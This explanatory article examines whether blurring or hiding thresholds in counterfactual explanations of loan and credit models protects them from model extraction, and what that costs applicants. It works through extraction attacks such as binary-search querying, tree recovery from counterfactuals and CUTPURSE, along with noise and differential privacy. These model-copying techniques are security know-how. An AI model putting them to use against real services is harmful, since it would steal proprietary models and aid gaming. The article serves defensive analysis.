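# Hiding decision thresholds in AI explanations: protection against model copying and the cost to users

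## Explanations that state a threshold, and the proposal to hide it

Lenders, insurers and employers use machine-learning models, programs that derive their rules from past cases, to decide on applications from the public. Many of these systems also give reasons, and a popular kind states a threshold, for example that the bank would have granted the loan if the applicant's savings had been above £1,000. The applicant can use that number, but it is also an exact piece of the bank's model, and a person who collects enough such pieces can assemble a working copy. Designers have therefore suggested showing a slightly wrong number, or replacing it with a phrase such as "slightly more savings". That would protect the bank but make the explanation less useful to the applicant, and few studies have measured both effects together.

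### A loan model with two thresholds

The clearest case is the decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests. Each test, or split, compares one feature of the applicant with a fixed value, the threshold. The result determines which test comes next, until the path ends at a leaf, which gives the decision. A learning algorithm chooses the features and thresholds using records of past borrowers.

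A simple loan model might be a decision tree with two splits. The first is "older than 25", and applicants who don't meet it are refused. The rest go on to the second, "savings above £1,000", and are approved if they meet it and refused if they don't. The tree therefore has three leaves, two for refusal and one for approval.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for a decision to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it as a way to explain automated decisions under European data protection law. In their example, an applicant is refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. Such an explanation should help people understand the decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change next time. Much of its appeal is that nobody has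 to look inside the model to do this.

For the two-split model the counterfactuals are short.

| Applicant | Explanation of the refusal | What it discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 23, savings £1,500 | Had you been older than 25, you would have got the loan | The age split |
| Aged 40, savings £400 | Had your savings been above £1,000, you would have got the loan | The savings split |
| Aged 22, savings £300 | Had you been older than 25, with savings above £1,000, you would have got the loan | Both splits |

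"Had you been older than 25" gives the first split of the tree directly, so a reader doesn't have to infer the threshold. The income example is less exact because it shows only that £45,000 is enough, and a threshold could lie anywhere between the applicant's actual income and that figure. But for Wachter and colleagues, the ideal counterfactual changes the facts as little as possible, which means stopping right at the threshold, though they add that the smallest change is not always the most helpful one. Such a precise counterfactual keeps the applicant from saving more than necessary, but it also reveals where the model's threshold is.

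### Copying a model from its answers

Model extraction means building a working copy of a model, called a surrogate, from the answers the model gives to queries. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes an attacker who can submit inputs and read the outputs but cannot see inside the model, and who wants a copy that agrees with the original on almost all inputs. Surrogate fidelity is the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the original give the same answer.

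Suppose 100 people apply to the bank. Twenty are 25 or younger, and fifty of the other eighty have savings above £1,000. An attacker who has seen only the first explanation in the table might build the surrogate "approve everyone older than 25". It matches the bank's decisions on the twenty young applicants and the fifty older savers, but approves the remaining thirty, whom the bank rejects, so its fidelity is 70%. With the second explanation, the attacker can raise the fidelity to 100%.

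*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a copy's fidelity, meaning how closely it matches the original model's decisions, from its accuracy, meaning how often it is right. If the bank wrongly turns away reliable 24-year-olds, a faithful copy also turns them away, while an accurate one lends to them. A competitor who steals a model to save the cost of making one mostly wants accuracy. Fidelity matters more to an attacker who wants to know where this bank makes mistakes.

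An attacker does not need explanations to copy a model. Tramèr and colleagues trained a decision tree on German Credit, a public set of loan records, put it on the commercial service BigML, and copied it perfectly with 1,150 queries. The replies contained a decision and a confidence score but no counterfactuals. The harm from stating a threshold is therefore only the marginal leakage, which is what the attacker gains beyond what the predictions alone would give.

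### Glass-Box, a loan model that answers questions

Kacper Sokol and Peter Flach, computer scientists at the University of Bristol, met the problem in a system of their own. Sokol and Flach (2018), in *Glass-Box*, presented a voice assistant, assembled from a Google do-it-yourself kit, that explains loan decisions in conversation. The user picks one of ten printed cards, each describing a fictional applicant. The device scans the card, runs the details through a decision tree that the two had trained on German Credit, and gives the result. After that the user can question it, by voice or by typing. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, describe the questions:

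- "Why?" brings the shortest counterfactual.
- "Why despite?" brings a counterfactual that leaves a chosen feature alone, for a user who cannot or will not change it.
- "Why given?" brings one that does involve a chosen feature.
- "What if?" works the other way round: the user supplies the change and gets the decision.

Glass-Box finds its explanations by searching the decision tree. It collects all the splits, describes each leaf by the splits on the path to it, and compares the applicant's leaf with every leaf that has the opposite decision. It then ranks the results by how much would have to change. Each time a user repeats "Why?", Glass-Box gives the next shortest explanation, until it reports that there are no more.

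In the two-split model, a 22-year-old with £300 who asks "Why?" gets both thresholds. A second "Why?" brings the reply that no further explanation exists, which is also informative because it rules out any other route to approval for that applicant. But a counterfactual lists only what would have to change, so if the tree also required fewer than four open loans, an applicant with one loan wouldn't learn about that requirement. An attacker can get round this by changing the applicant's details, because Glass-Box accepts corrections such as "I am 27 years old, not 45" and nothing stops a user from asking about people who don't exist.

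Glass-Box derives its explanations from the same tree that makes the decisions, so they are perfectly faithful, meaning always true of the model. Sokol and Flach count that as a strength, and it is one for an applicant. It is also why the leak is so bad, because the thresholds revealed are the model's own. Some tools explain a complicated model through a simpler approximation, and their thresholds come from the approximation, so they may be slightly off. Sokol and Flach expect those tools to leak too, but less.

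The evidence on how people liked Glass-Box is limited. Sokol and Flach gathered free-form comments from 6 experts at a large AI conference and 11 visitors to a public research festival. They approached only people who had already shown an interest in the device, and they had no comparison group. Many participants were satisfied with the answers and found the personalised explanations closer to what they wanted than the default one. Several disliked the synthetic voice ("slow", "clunky"), and some switched to text. The most common worry was that nobody could argue with the machine or persuade it that a case was more complicated than the explanation allowed. Glass-Box gave everyone the exact values, so these comments provide no evidence about hiding thresholds.

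An example in Sokol and Flach (2019), *Counterfactual Explanations of Machine Learning Predictions*, shows how much a single answer can disclose. They trained a second tree on anonymised credit-bureau records released by FICO, the American credit-scoring company, to predict whether a borrower would fall at least 90 days behind in the first two years of a credit account. For one person with the prediction "Bad", the system produced a counterfactual that disclosed four conditions from the tree. The prediction would have been "Good" with fewer than three instalment accounts carrying a balance (the person had three), fewer than three revolving accounts carrying a balance (the person had five), no overdue accounts with a derogatory mark in the public record (there were two), and at most two new loans in the past twelve months (there were five). FICO keeps its real scoring algorithm secret, partly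 to stop people from gaming it.

Sokol and Flach asked how many explanations, and for how many applicants, an attacker would need to rebuild the tree from such replies, but they did not try to rebuild it and left the question open. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) answered a version of the question in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*. Their algorithm recovers a decision tree exactly if the service always returns the closest counterfactual, and they prove an upper limit on the number of queries it needs.

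### What Sokol and Flach proposed

*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* covers the remedy in two sentences. Designers can limit how many explanations an untrustworthy user may request, or they can obscure the numerical thresholds. They can obscure the thresholds by injecting random noise, "possibly at the expense of explainees' trust", or by replacing the numbers with what the paper calls quantitative adjectives, such as "slightly older", which were "shown to enhance user satisfaction". (Verbal quantifier is the better name, since the phrase gives the direction and rough size of a change without a number.) The paper cites a 2014 workshop paper by Or Biran and Kathleen McKeown for the claim about satisfaction, but offers no source or experiment for the other claims. It says only that these measures control the leak "to some extent".

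A companion paper from the same year has a longer menu. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, drew up a checklist of properties that the makers of an explanation tool should document, and one entry deals with information leakage. It suggests:

- shorter explanations, so that a reply like the FICO one would give fewer conditions at a time;
- explanations for aggregated data in place of a single case;
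- k-anonymity, which means coarsening records until each matches at least k − 1 others, for instance by turning "aged 23" into "aged 20 to 29";
- fuzzy thresholds, and general directions of change such as "slightly more".

The entry does not specify how fuzzy a threshold should be or how an engineer would choose. *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) later tested one of the listed options, k-anonymity, by applying it to counterfactuals at its mildest setting, k = 2. Sensitive attributes were safer in most cases, but far fewer of the explanations were still valid, meaning that they described a change that would reverse the decision.

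Two other entries on the checklist fit poorly with the proposal. The first is stability, meaning that the same input should always get the same explanation. A system that adds fresh noise to every reply breaks this rule, since a customer who asks twice could be told that the savings threshold is £960 and then that it is £1,030. The second is that people should be able to act on explanations, and the checklist gives an explanation about age as an example of a useless one. A 23-year-old told "had you been older than 25" can only wait or complain that the bank discriminates, although the age split is as useful as any other to someone copying the tree.

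### Copying, gaming and exposing training data

Sokol and Flach mention that an adversary might use leaked thresholds to reverse-engineer the model or to game it. Copying the model requires all the splits, but gaming it requires only the split that led to the rejection, which one explanation supplies. In an example from the 2019 paper, which uses the German Credit tree, the system told a rejected applicant that the loan would have gone through with more than £100 in a savings account, with no savings account, or with the account's status unknown. An applicant with £50 in savings could see from this that it would help to leave the account off the form.

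Gaming can also be hard to separate from behaviour that a bank should welcome. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025), a survey of research on people who adapt to decision rules, distinguishes the two by whether the behaviour causes a real improvement. Taking out more credit cards to raise a score is gaming because it leaves a person no more creditworthy, whereas a student who studies harder to pass an admission threshold becomes a better candidate. In the two-split model, suppose one applicant borrows £700 from a brother for the week of the application and another saves £700 over a year, both aiming for the stated threshold of £1,000. Hiding the threshold hinders both of them, and possibly hinders the saver more, because the borrower can ask the brother for £1,000 to be safe.

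Explanations can also expose training data, a separate harm that falls on past customers. In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a person's record was used to train the model. In model inversion, the attacker reconstructs private details. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that exploit explanations. Thirteen covered extraction, nine membership inference and four inversion, with one study counted in two groups. They conclude that no defence works well against every attack. Babaei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*, showed that released counterfactuals resemble real records closely enough for attacks designed against synthetic data to succeed on them.

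The items in the Fact Sheets address more than one harm. k-anonymity and aggregation mainly protect the people in the data, while fuzzy thresholds and verbal quantifiers protect the model. Blurring a bank's thresholds therefore does not by itself protect its customers' records. The harms are sometimes connected, however, because a stolen copy of a model can help an attacker target the training data or evade a fraud detector, as Tramèr and colleagues point out.

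### The premises

The argument that hiding thresholds protects models from copying depends on four claims. These claims had very different levels of support when Sokol and Flach made them.

1. **Exact values help an attacker.** For Glass-Box this holds by construction, since every explanation contains at least one split. How much it helps someone who can already see the decisions is a matter for experiment. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, supplied an early one, in which counterfactuals led to high-fidelity copies even on small query budgets.
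2. **Hiding the values removes that help.** This was conjecture. A system that conceals the 25 and still answers "What if I were 26?" has left a second way to the same threshold.
3. **Noise costs trust.** The word "possibly" marks this as conjecture too. It is also ambiguous, because users may never notice the noise, and what they state about their trust in a questionnaire can differ from whether they follow the system's advice.
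4. **Words please users.** This is the only one of the four with a citation behind it, and the citation is to a single study.

If all four are true, verbal quantifiers protect the bank and make customers happier, but customers can be satisfied with an explanation they can't use. Suppose noise changes the stated threshold from £1,000 to £930. If the 40-year-old with £400 saves until the account holds £950, the bank will refuse the loan again because the balance is still below £1,000.

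## How much a stated threshold adds to what predictions already reveal

To measure marginal leakage, one has to compare two attackers who are alike in everything except that one of them also receives explanations.

### Marginal leakage as a subtraction

Oksuz and colleagues write that comparison as a formula:

marginal leakage = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

M measures the success of an attack A, for example by surrogate fidelity. The attacker sees the predictions o, has background knowledge K, such as a set of typical applications, and can send Q queries. The explanations e appear only in the first term. If an attack reaches 94% fidelity with explanations and 90% without them, the marginal leakage is four percentage points. One can also measure it by how many fewer queries an attacker needs to reach the same fidelity with explanations.

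Hiding a threshold can reduce the attacker's success by at most this difference. An attacker who receives a blurred threshold can ignore it and use the predictions, so blurring cannot reduce the attacker's success below the second term. Even if the bank in the example made its explanations useless, the attacker would still get a copy that agrees with the original on 90% of inputs.

The limit is only as accurate as the estimate of the second term. If researchers compare a sophisticated attack that uses explanations with a crude one that doesn't, some of the difference comes from the attack design. Oksuz and colleagues found that many studies change the query strategy, the training method or the type of surrogate at the same time as they add explanations. They single out an attack on image classifiers by Yan and colleagues, who ran the same design with and without explanations, as a cleaner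 test. The explanations raised the copy's accuracy by up to 1.25 percentage points on the image set where they helped least and up to 9.25 points on the one where they helped most.

### Fourteen predictions or one explanation

In the two-split loan model, one exact explanation gives the £1,000 savings threshold at once, while an attacker using only predictions needs about fourteen of them. This assumes the attacker starts out knowing only that the threshold is a whole number of pounds between £0 and £10,000. The attacker invents a 40-year-old applicant with savings of £5,000, and the bank approves, so the threshold must be below £5,000. The next two invented applicants have £2,500 and £1,250, and each answer halves the remaining range. Thirteen yes-or-no answers can separate only 2^13 = 8,192 possibilities, but fourteen can separate 16,384, which is enough to cover the full range.

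This advantage shrinks quickly with each prediction, so how much the bank's explanation leaks depends on how many queries the attacker can make. If the savings of applicants over 25 are spread evenly across the range, an attacker who has seen one prediction knows that the threshold is below £5,000 and might guess £2,500. This copy misjudges those with savings between £1,000 and £2,500, so its fidelity is 85%. The explanation would raise that to 100%, a gain of 15 points. After five predictions, the attacker knows that the threshold is between £938 and £1,250. A guess in the middle gives a fidelity of about 99%, so the explanation adds about one point, and after fourteen predictions it adds nothing.

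Finding the threshold to the nearest penny takes 20 predictions, only six more than finding it to the nearest pound.

All this assumes that the attacker already knows savings matter and knows to vary them for a 40-year-old. The bank refuses a 23-year-old at every level of savings, so fourteen queries about that applicant would reveal nothing about the savings split. An explanation gives the feature as well as the value. Wang, Qian and Miao (2022) point out in *DualCF*, a study of copying models from counterfactuals, that the smallest change that reverses a decision tends to involve the features with the most weight. A counterfactual therefore shows both which features are important and where the decision changes.

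On a long application form, knowing which feature to change may help an attacker more than knowing the threshold. If the form has 20 fields and the attacker starts from a refused application, setting each field in turn to a favourable value takes up to 20 predictions, before any search for the threshold. If two fields have to change together, as for the 22-year-old with £300, no single change works and there are 190 pairs to try. An attacker who also has an approved application can find shortcuts. Noise and verbal quantifiers don't hide which feature matters. "Slightly more savings" still gives the feature and the direction, so the attacker only has to search for the threshold, which takes few predictions.

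### Models that add up points

A single explanation can fully reveal some models, such as linear models, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and compare the total with a cut-off. Linear models are common in banking, where regulators want decisions that banks can document and explain. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many answers to each type of query an attacker needs to recover a linear model.

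Suppose the bank approves anyone whose savings plus twice their income, both in thousands of pounds, come to at least 100. An applicant with an income of 30 and savings of 20 scores 80. If the service measures distance in a straight line, the nearest approved point is an income of 38 and savings of 24. An attacker can work out the whole model from this one reply. Income rises by 8 and savings by 4, so income has twice the weight of savings, and putting the new values into the formula gives the cut-off, 2 × 38 + 24 = 100.

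The result depends on how the service measures distance. If it adds up the changes to each feature, the smallest change is to raise income alone, from 30 to 40, and the reply doesn't reveal the exact weight on savings. In that case, Otto and colleagues prove that the attacker needs at most one more explanation than there are features, so three here and 21 for a form with 20 fields. An explanation that changes one feature is also the easiest for an applicant to follow, so a simple explanation can reveal less about the model than a complicated one, at least for linear models.

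With predictions alone, the attacker can approximate the weights as closely as desired, and the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the precision, as in the savings search. These results are mathematical proofs that assume the service always returns the exact nearest counterfactual and the features can take any value.

### Experiments in which explanations helped

The models in most experiments are too complicated to recover by arithmetic, so the attacker trains a surrogate on what the service returns. Aïvodji and colleagues did this with small neural networks on three public datasets. The best known is Adult, which is drawn from the 1994 US census and used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For each record the attacker submitted, the service returned a prediction and a counterfactual, and the surrogate learned from both.

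Fidelity depended on what the attacker knew about the people in the data. With 1,000 queries and real records from the same source, it was about 94% on the Adult dataset. An attacker who knew only the distribution of each feature separately (for example, how common each age is, but not how age relates to education) still reached about 93%. With entirely random records, fidelity was between 84% and 86%. Receiving several different counterfactuals per query also helped the attacker, but knowing the design of the bank's network gave no real advantage.

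Aïvodji and colleagues trained a copy on 8,059 predictions without explanations, and it reached 81%. The 13-point gap between 81% and 94% is not a reliable measure of the marginal leakage. The attack without explanations had eight times as many queries, which makes the gap look too small, but it was also weak, which makes the gap look too large. About 76% of the people in the Adult data earn no more than $50,000, so a program that predicted this for everyone would be right about 76% of the time. The copy trained on predictions was right equally often, so it may have learned little more than to predict the lower income for everyone.

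COMPAS, a set of records on criminal defendants in Florida, shows the same weakness. The copy trained on predictions alone went from 71% fidelity to 85% when the attacker tried several network designs and kept the best. The attack with counterfactuals reached about 93%, so this small extra effort removed most of the apparent benefit of explanations. Counterfactuals do have a built-in advantage, because every refusal comes with an approval and the copy trains on equal numbers of each. But an attacker could probably achieve some of that balance by choosing queries more carefully.

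Wang and colleagues made a fairer comparison. They gave all the surrogates the same architecture and training, varied the number of queries, and averaged 100 runs for each number. They used two artificial datasets and three real ones, two of which concern credit. Their own method also corrects a fault in the earlier attack. Suppose the bank refuses a person with £400 and approves one with £1,001. A surrogate trained on these two cases will tend to put the threshold midway between them, near £700, although the real one is just below £1,001. Wang and colleagues therefore request an explanation of the approved case as well. This returns a refusal at about £1,000, which leaves the surrogate almost no room to misplace the threshold.

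The attacks that used counterfactuals beat those that used only predictions on all five datasets, and the new method did best when queries were few. The gap between all the methods shrank as the number of queries grew, because enough predictions can train a good surrogate on their own. The savings search follows the same pattern. For these models, explanations mainly make copying faster and have less effect on how good the copy eventually gets.

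### Exact copies of trees and forests

For decision trees, explanations seem to add something that predictions can't easily replace. Khouna and colleagues start with the whole range of possible applicants, pick one in the middle and ask for the nearest counterfactual. The counterfactual lies on a split, so they cut the range in two at that value and repeat this in each part. When the service reports that a part contains no counterfactual, everyone in it gets the same decision, so they stop dividing it.

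Copying the two-split loan model takes five requests. Two return the thresholds, and the other three return nothing, which proves that the decision changes nowhere else. With predictions alone, finding the savings threshold takes about 14 queries, and finding the age threshold among whole years from 18 to 79 takes six. That is only about 20 queries, but the attacker would still not know whether the model had other splits. For example, the bank might refuse 60-year-olds with savings between £7,000 and £7,100. Without some assumption about the size of the tree, ruling out all such exceptions would mean testing all 620,000 combinations of age and savings.

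Khouna and colleagues tested their method on five datasets, including German Credit and Adult. To recover a tree exactly, it usually needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than the method Tramèr and colleagues had used to copy their German Credit tree. The older method uses no counterfactuals, but it needs something in each reply that identifies the leaf.

Khouna and colleagues also copied random forests, which combine the votes of many trees. A forest of 100 trees trained on COMPAS had over 18,000 nodes (splits and leaves), and they recovered its decisions exactly with about 130 queries. So few queries were enough partly because large forests are redundant, and one much smaller tree can make the same decisions. This version of COMPAS also has only five features, which makes the forest easier to copy. In the worst case, the number of queries grows very quickly with the number of features.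 With five features and four splits on each, the method could need 6,249 queries.

Exact recovery requires a service that returns the nearest counterfactual within any range the attacker specifies. Few real services do this, an objection Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raise in *CUTPURSE*. Glass-Box lets a user hold a feature fixed by asking "Why despite?", but not restrict it to a range, such as savings between £1,000 and £5,000.

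The attack does not need the nearest counterfactual overall, however. In a further experiment, Khouna and colleagues used a simple search that found any applicant with the opposite decision, then moved back towards the original applicant until the decision changed. The attack on the 100-tree forest again took about 130 requests. On Adult, the search sometimes missed counterfactuals that existed, and the copies had close to perfect but not perfect fidelity. An attacker who receives rough counterfactuals can refine them in the same way using predictions alone, so a slightly wrong threshold is unlikely to stop the attack.

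### An attack that did better without explanations

Magara and colleagues analyzed AUTOLYCUS, an existing attack that uses explanations to choose its next queries. They wanted to find out which part of the explanation made the attack effective, and whether an attacker needed the service to supply it.

The explanations came from two popular tools, LIME and SHAP, which both rank features by their influence on a prediction. LIME also sorts each numerical feature into bins before fitting a simple model to cases near the one being explained. An applicant with £400 in savings might learn that "savings between £300 and £900" counted against the application. The £300 and £900 are bin edges, but they look very much like thresholds to a reader.

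The experiments covered all 30 combinations of six datasets and five types of model. On average, using the rankings to choose which features to vary did no better than choosing at random, with a mean difference of −0.16 points for SHAP and −0.64 for LIME, both too small to tell from zero. This may not conflict with the idea that naming the feature is valuable, because a ranking only lists what had influence, while a counterfactual gives a change that reverses the decision. An attack that keeps varying the top three features may also neglect the less important ones, which a copy has to get right too. Magara and colleagues tested only this use of rankings.

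The bin edges helped by 6.7 points on average. The largest gain was 41 points, for a logistic regression (a type of linear model) that recommended one of 17 crops from data such as soil and weather measurements. That result alone would be a strong reason to hide the edges.

Magara and colleagues then let the attacker calculate the edges. By default, LIME puts them at the values that divide its background data into four equal groups, and anyone with similar data can do the same. In the 12 combinations where the service's edges had clearly helped, the attacker's edges worked as well, with an average advantage of 0.7 points that is within the noise. For the crop model, edges calculated from just one example of each crop gave a gain of 40.7 points, compared with 40.9 for the real edges.

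CUTPURSE, the attack they built from these findings, never requests an explanation. It calculates its own edges, spreads its queries more widely, and searches between pairs of records with different predictions by halving the distance eight times, which would bring the savings search to within about £40. The fidelity of the copies was as follows:

| What the attacker uses besides predictions | Mean of all 30 combinations | Decision tree, crop data |
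|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.8% | 40.0% |
| LIME's ranking, with the edges withheld | 69.6% | 39.7% |
| LIME's ranking and edges (AUTOLYCUS) | 76.3% | 77.6% |
| Edges from the attacker's own data | 76.8% | 77.9% |
| Own edges and better searching (CUTPURSE) | 80.1% | 89.9% |

The first three attacks alone suggest that withholding the edges cuts the fidelity of the copied crop tree almost in half. The fourth attack recovers that loss without the edges, and the fifth does better than AUTOLYCUS did with the explanations. The marginal leakage from LIME's edges looks like 38 points if the attacker without explanations is naive, but roughly zero if that attacker has some typical data and uses it.

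CUTPURSE has requirements of its own:

- The attacker starts with a few realistic records, at least one for each possible answer.
- The service returns probabilities along with its decisions.
- The surrogate is the same type of model as the original, so the attacker has to know or guess the type.
- The budget is large enough, at 1,000 queries for most of the datasets. With only 100, CUTPURSE sometimes did worse than AUTOLYCUS with the edges withheld.

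Its advantage is also limited to numerical features. On the two datasets made up entirely of categories, it was 2.5 points worse than AUTOLYCUS on average, and for one model its fidelity was 71%, compared with 81.5% for AUTOLYCUS. When Magara and colleagues gave the attacker records of only 6 of the 17 crops, or 4 of the 10 digits in a handwriting dataset, the service's edges were better in all eight combinations they tried, by 5.4 points on average. So withholding LIME's edges does hinder an attacker who knows little about the population. Magara and colleagues do not extend the result to other kinds of explanation, and none of their tests included counterfactuals.

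### Numbers from the model and numbers from the data

An exact number was very useful to Khouna and colleagues but replaceable for Magara and colleagues because the two numbers are of different kinds. If the bank raised its savings threshold from £1,000 to £2,000 and changed nothing else, the counterfactual for the 40-year-old with £400 would also change from £1,000 to £2,000, because that number is a split in the model. LIME's edges would stay at £300 and £900. They depend only on the background data, in which a quarter of people have less than £300 and half have less than £900, so they would be the same for any model, even one that ignored savings.

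As a rough test, a designer can check whether a number in an explanation would stay the same if the model changed. If it would, hiding it protects the model only from attackers who have no similar data. Thresholds in a tree's counterfactuals would change with the model, so they contain something to protect. However, hiding them gives less protection than this suggests, because an attacker can also find a real threshold from predictions, using about fourteen queries. To get the edges, the attacker needs a small sample of data.

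LIME has another setting that places its edges using the labels in the data as well as the feature values. Magara and colleagues gave the attacker two records of each class, labelled with the service's own predictions, and the attacker's edges again performed about as well as the service's. The differences ranged from 2.7 points in the attacker's favour to 3.7 points in the service's favour.

### Explanations that attackers make for themselves

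Oksuz and colleagues distinguish between explanations that a service releases and explanations that an attacker derives. A service releases an explanation in reply to a query, so it can make the explanation less precise, limit how many it gives, or refuse to give one. An attacker derives an explanation from predictions, for instance by training a surrogate model and explaining that. The savings search is a very simple example of a derived explanation. After fourteen predictions, the attacker can write "had your savings been above £1,000, you would have got the loan", even though the bank never provided that explanation.

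Blurring released explanations does not affect explanations that attackers derive themselves. In the image-classifier experiments that Oksuz and colleagues review, attackers who derived their own explanations kept part of the advantage that released ones would have given them. Conversely, one defence against membership inference distorts the confidence scores that come with predictions but leaves explanations unprotected, so attacks that used explanations still worked well against it.

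A blurred threshold also narrows the attacker's search. If the bank's figure is certain to be within £50 of the truth, about 100 possible values remain, and seven predictions are enough to find the right one. Glass-Box lets users ask "What if?" questions about invented people for free, so blurring would delay an attacker there by a minute or two. Seven predictions are harder to get from a bank that takes only real applications, because each query needs a real person willing to apply, and an attacker who submitted the same 40-year-old seven times with different savings would probably attract attention.

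Hiding the value protects the model best against someone who cannot choose the queries, such as a person who collects refusal letters from other applicants. Otto and colleagues also studied this situation for linear models, and worked out which other decisions someone can infer from a fixed set of answers. In the savings split, for example, a collector might know of three applicants over 25. The bank refused two, who had savings of £400 and £900, and approved the third, who had £1,300. The decisions alone place the threshold somewhere between £900 and £1,300, while a single exact explanation would place it at £1,000. Without that explanation, the collector can narrow the range only when another applicant's savings fall within it. But a guess of £1,100 would be wrong only about people with savings between £1,000 and £1,100.

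## Adding random noise to the stated values

Noise injection means adding a random amount to a value before showing it to the user. In the two-split loan model, the bank might draw −£70 and tell the 40-year-old with £400 that savings above £930 would have been enough. How well this works depends on how often the bank draws a new amount and on which part of the system gets the noise. There are five main variants:

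- Fresh noise: the bank draws a new amount for every reply.
- Noise fixed per query: the program derives the amount from the applicant's details, so the same question always gets the same answer. An attacker can still get a new draw by changing a detail that makes no difference to the decision, such as raising the savings from £400 to £401.
- Noise fixed per model: the bank draws one amount for each threshold and uses it in every reply, so everyone hears £930.
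- Noise in training the explainer: some services train a separate program to produce counterfactuals. Noise during its training makes the program less exact, but afterwards it gives the same answer to the same question.
- Noise in training the model: this moves the real threshold, perhaps to £980, and the bank then lends by the new one. An exact explanation of the noisier model leaks the new threshold just as the old explanation leaked £1,000.

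Noise on a finished explanation leaves the bank's decisions alone, while noise in training the model can change who gets a loan.

### Averaging the noise away

Designers often draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. Its density is f(x) = (1/2b)·e^(−|x|/b), where the scale b is also the average size of the error. If the bank uses a scale of £100, half of the stated values lie within £69 of the real threshold, and one in twenty is off by more than £300. The standard deviation is √2 × £100, or about £141. The bank is invented, and its figures here and below come from the formula, not from an experiment.

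If each answer gets fresh noise, anyone can estimate the true value by asking repeatedly and averaging the answers. The standard deviation of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so it is about £45 for ten answers and £14 for a hundred. With Laplace noise, the median of a hundred answers is more accurate than the average, with a standard deviation of roughly £10.

In 95% of cases, the real threshold lies within £300 of the stated one, so a single noisy answer leaves about 600 possible values. This cuts the search from fourteen predictions to ten. An attacker who can ask "What if?" questions for free would therefore have little reason to collect more noisy answers.

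If the noise is fixed per model, every reply states the same threshold, say £930, so averaging replies doesn't recover the true £1,000. But the attacker may not need the true threshold. A copy that uses £930 is wrong only about applicants with savings between £930 and £1,000. If savings are spread evenly up to £10,000, as before, that is 0.7% of applicants over 25. The average error over all possible draws of the noise is £100, so on average the copy agrees with the bank on about 99% of these applicants.

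Glass-Box would also reveal this noise in conversation. If a user is told that £930 is enough, then asks "What if I had £950?" and gets a refusal, they learn that the stated value is too low.

Damaging the copy takes much more noise. At a scale of £1,000, a copy built on one fixed draw would still agree with the bank on about 92% of applicants over 25. At that scale, 18% of the possible draws would put the stated savings threshold below zero, and 27% would put it below the £400 the 40-year-old already has in the account.

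### What the noise costs an applicant

Noise that makes a copied model wrong about 1% of people can make the advice to applicants wrong half of the time. Most people's savings are far from the £1,000 threshold, so a small error in it doesn't change how the copy treats them. But an applicant who follows the explanation stops saving at the stated value. If that value is too low, their savings end up in the narrow range between it and the real threshold, where the model still rejects them.

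Recourse validity is the share of people who would get the other decision if they did what the explanation says. With symmetric noise, the stated value falls short of the real threshold half of the time, so recourse validity is 50%. When the value is too low, the average shortfall is £100. Fresh noise for each explanation gives applicants different errors, while noise fixed per model gives them all the same one. If that shared error is −£70, the bank will refuse everyone who saves exactly the amount stated in the letter.

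A bank can fix this by adding a fixed amount, called padding, on top of the noise. With padding p, the stated value is too low with probability ½·e^(−p/b). Setting this probability to 5% gives p = b × ln 10, or about £230. The advice is then valid 95% of the time, but the stated value averages £1,230. The 40-year-old with £400 has to save £830 instead of £600, which at £50 a month takes nearly 17 months instead of 12. Making the advice valid 99% of the time requires padding of £391.

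Padding adds no protection against an attacker who knows about it, since they can subtract the £230. A bank that fixes its noise per model can also do better than padding by drawing the noise only from the positive half of the distribution. Everyone who follows the advice then gets the loan, at an average extra cost of £100, and a copy built on the stated value is as inaccurate as before.

Noise does more harm when a reply states several conditions, because all of them must be strict enough. The 22-year-old with £300 gets two thresholds, and with independent symmetric noise both are high enough only a quarter of the time. Noise can also change small whole numbers by a large proportion. The FICO counterfactual set limits on four counts, such as fewer than three instalment accounts with a balance. If the system added Laplace noise of scale 1 to each limit and rounded the result, a given limit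 would stay the same only 39% of the time and would be too lenient 30% of the time. All four limits would be strict enough in about 24% of replies. A borrower who followed one of the other replies could close several accounts and still get the prediction "Bad".

### What differential privacy promises

Noise in this field often comes with a guarantee called differential privacy, which limits what anyone can learn about a single record. Consider two sets of training data, D and D′, that differ in one person's record. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

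Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

When ε is small, any given output is about as likely with that person's data as without it, so the output reveals little about them. A looser version adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side of the inequality.

The standard method for protecting a single number is to add Laplace noise with a scale equal to the number's sensitivity, the most that one record could change it, divided by ε. If removing any one past customer could move the savings threshold by at most £100, noise of scale £100 gives a guarantee of ε = 1. A stated value of £900 is then e, or about 2.7, times as likely if the real threshold is £1,000 as if it is £1,100, and no stated value gives a larger ratio between the two cases. Each fresh reply weakens the guarantee because the values of ε add up, so a hundred fresh replies guarantee only ε = 100, which is practically worthless. If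 the bank draws the noise once for each model, that draw counts only once, however often the bank repeats the resulting value.

This noise does not keep the model secret. Suppose the bank has a million past customers and no single record can move the threshold by more than £1. Noise of scale £1 is then enough for ε = 1. The bank might state £1,001, which protects every customer's record but still gives the attacker the threshold almost exactly. A threshold learned from a million people reveals almost nothing about any one of them, so differential privacy does not require hiding it. The more data the bank has, the less noise it needs to add.

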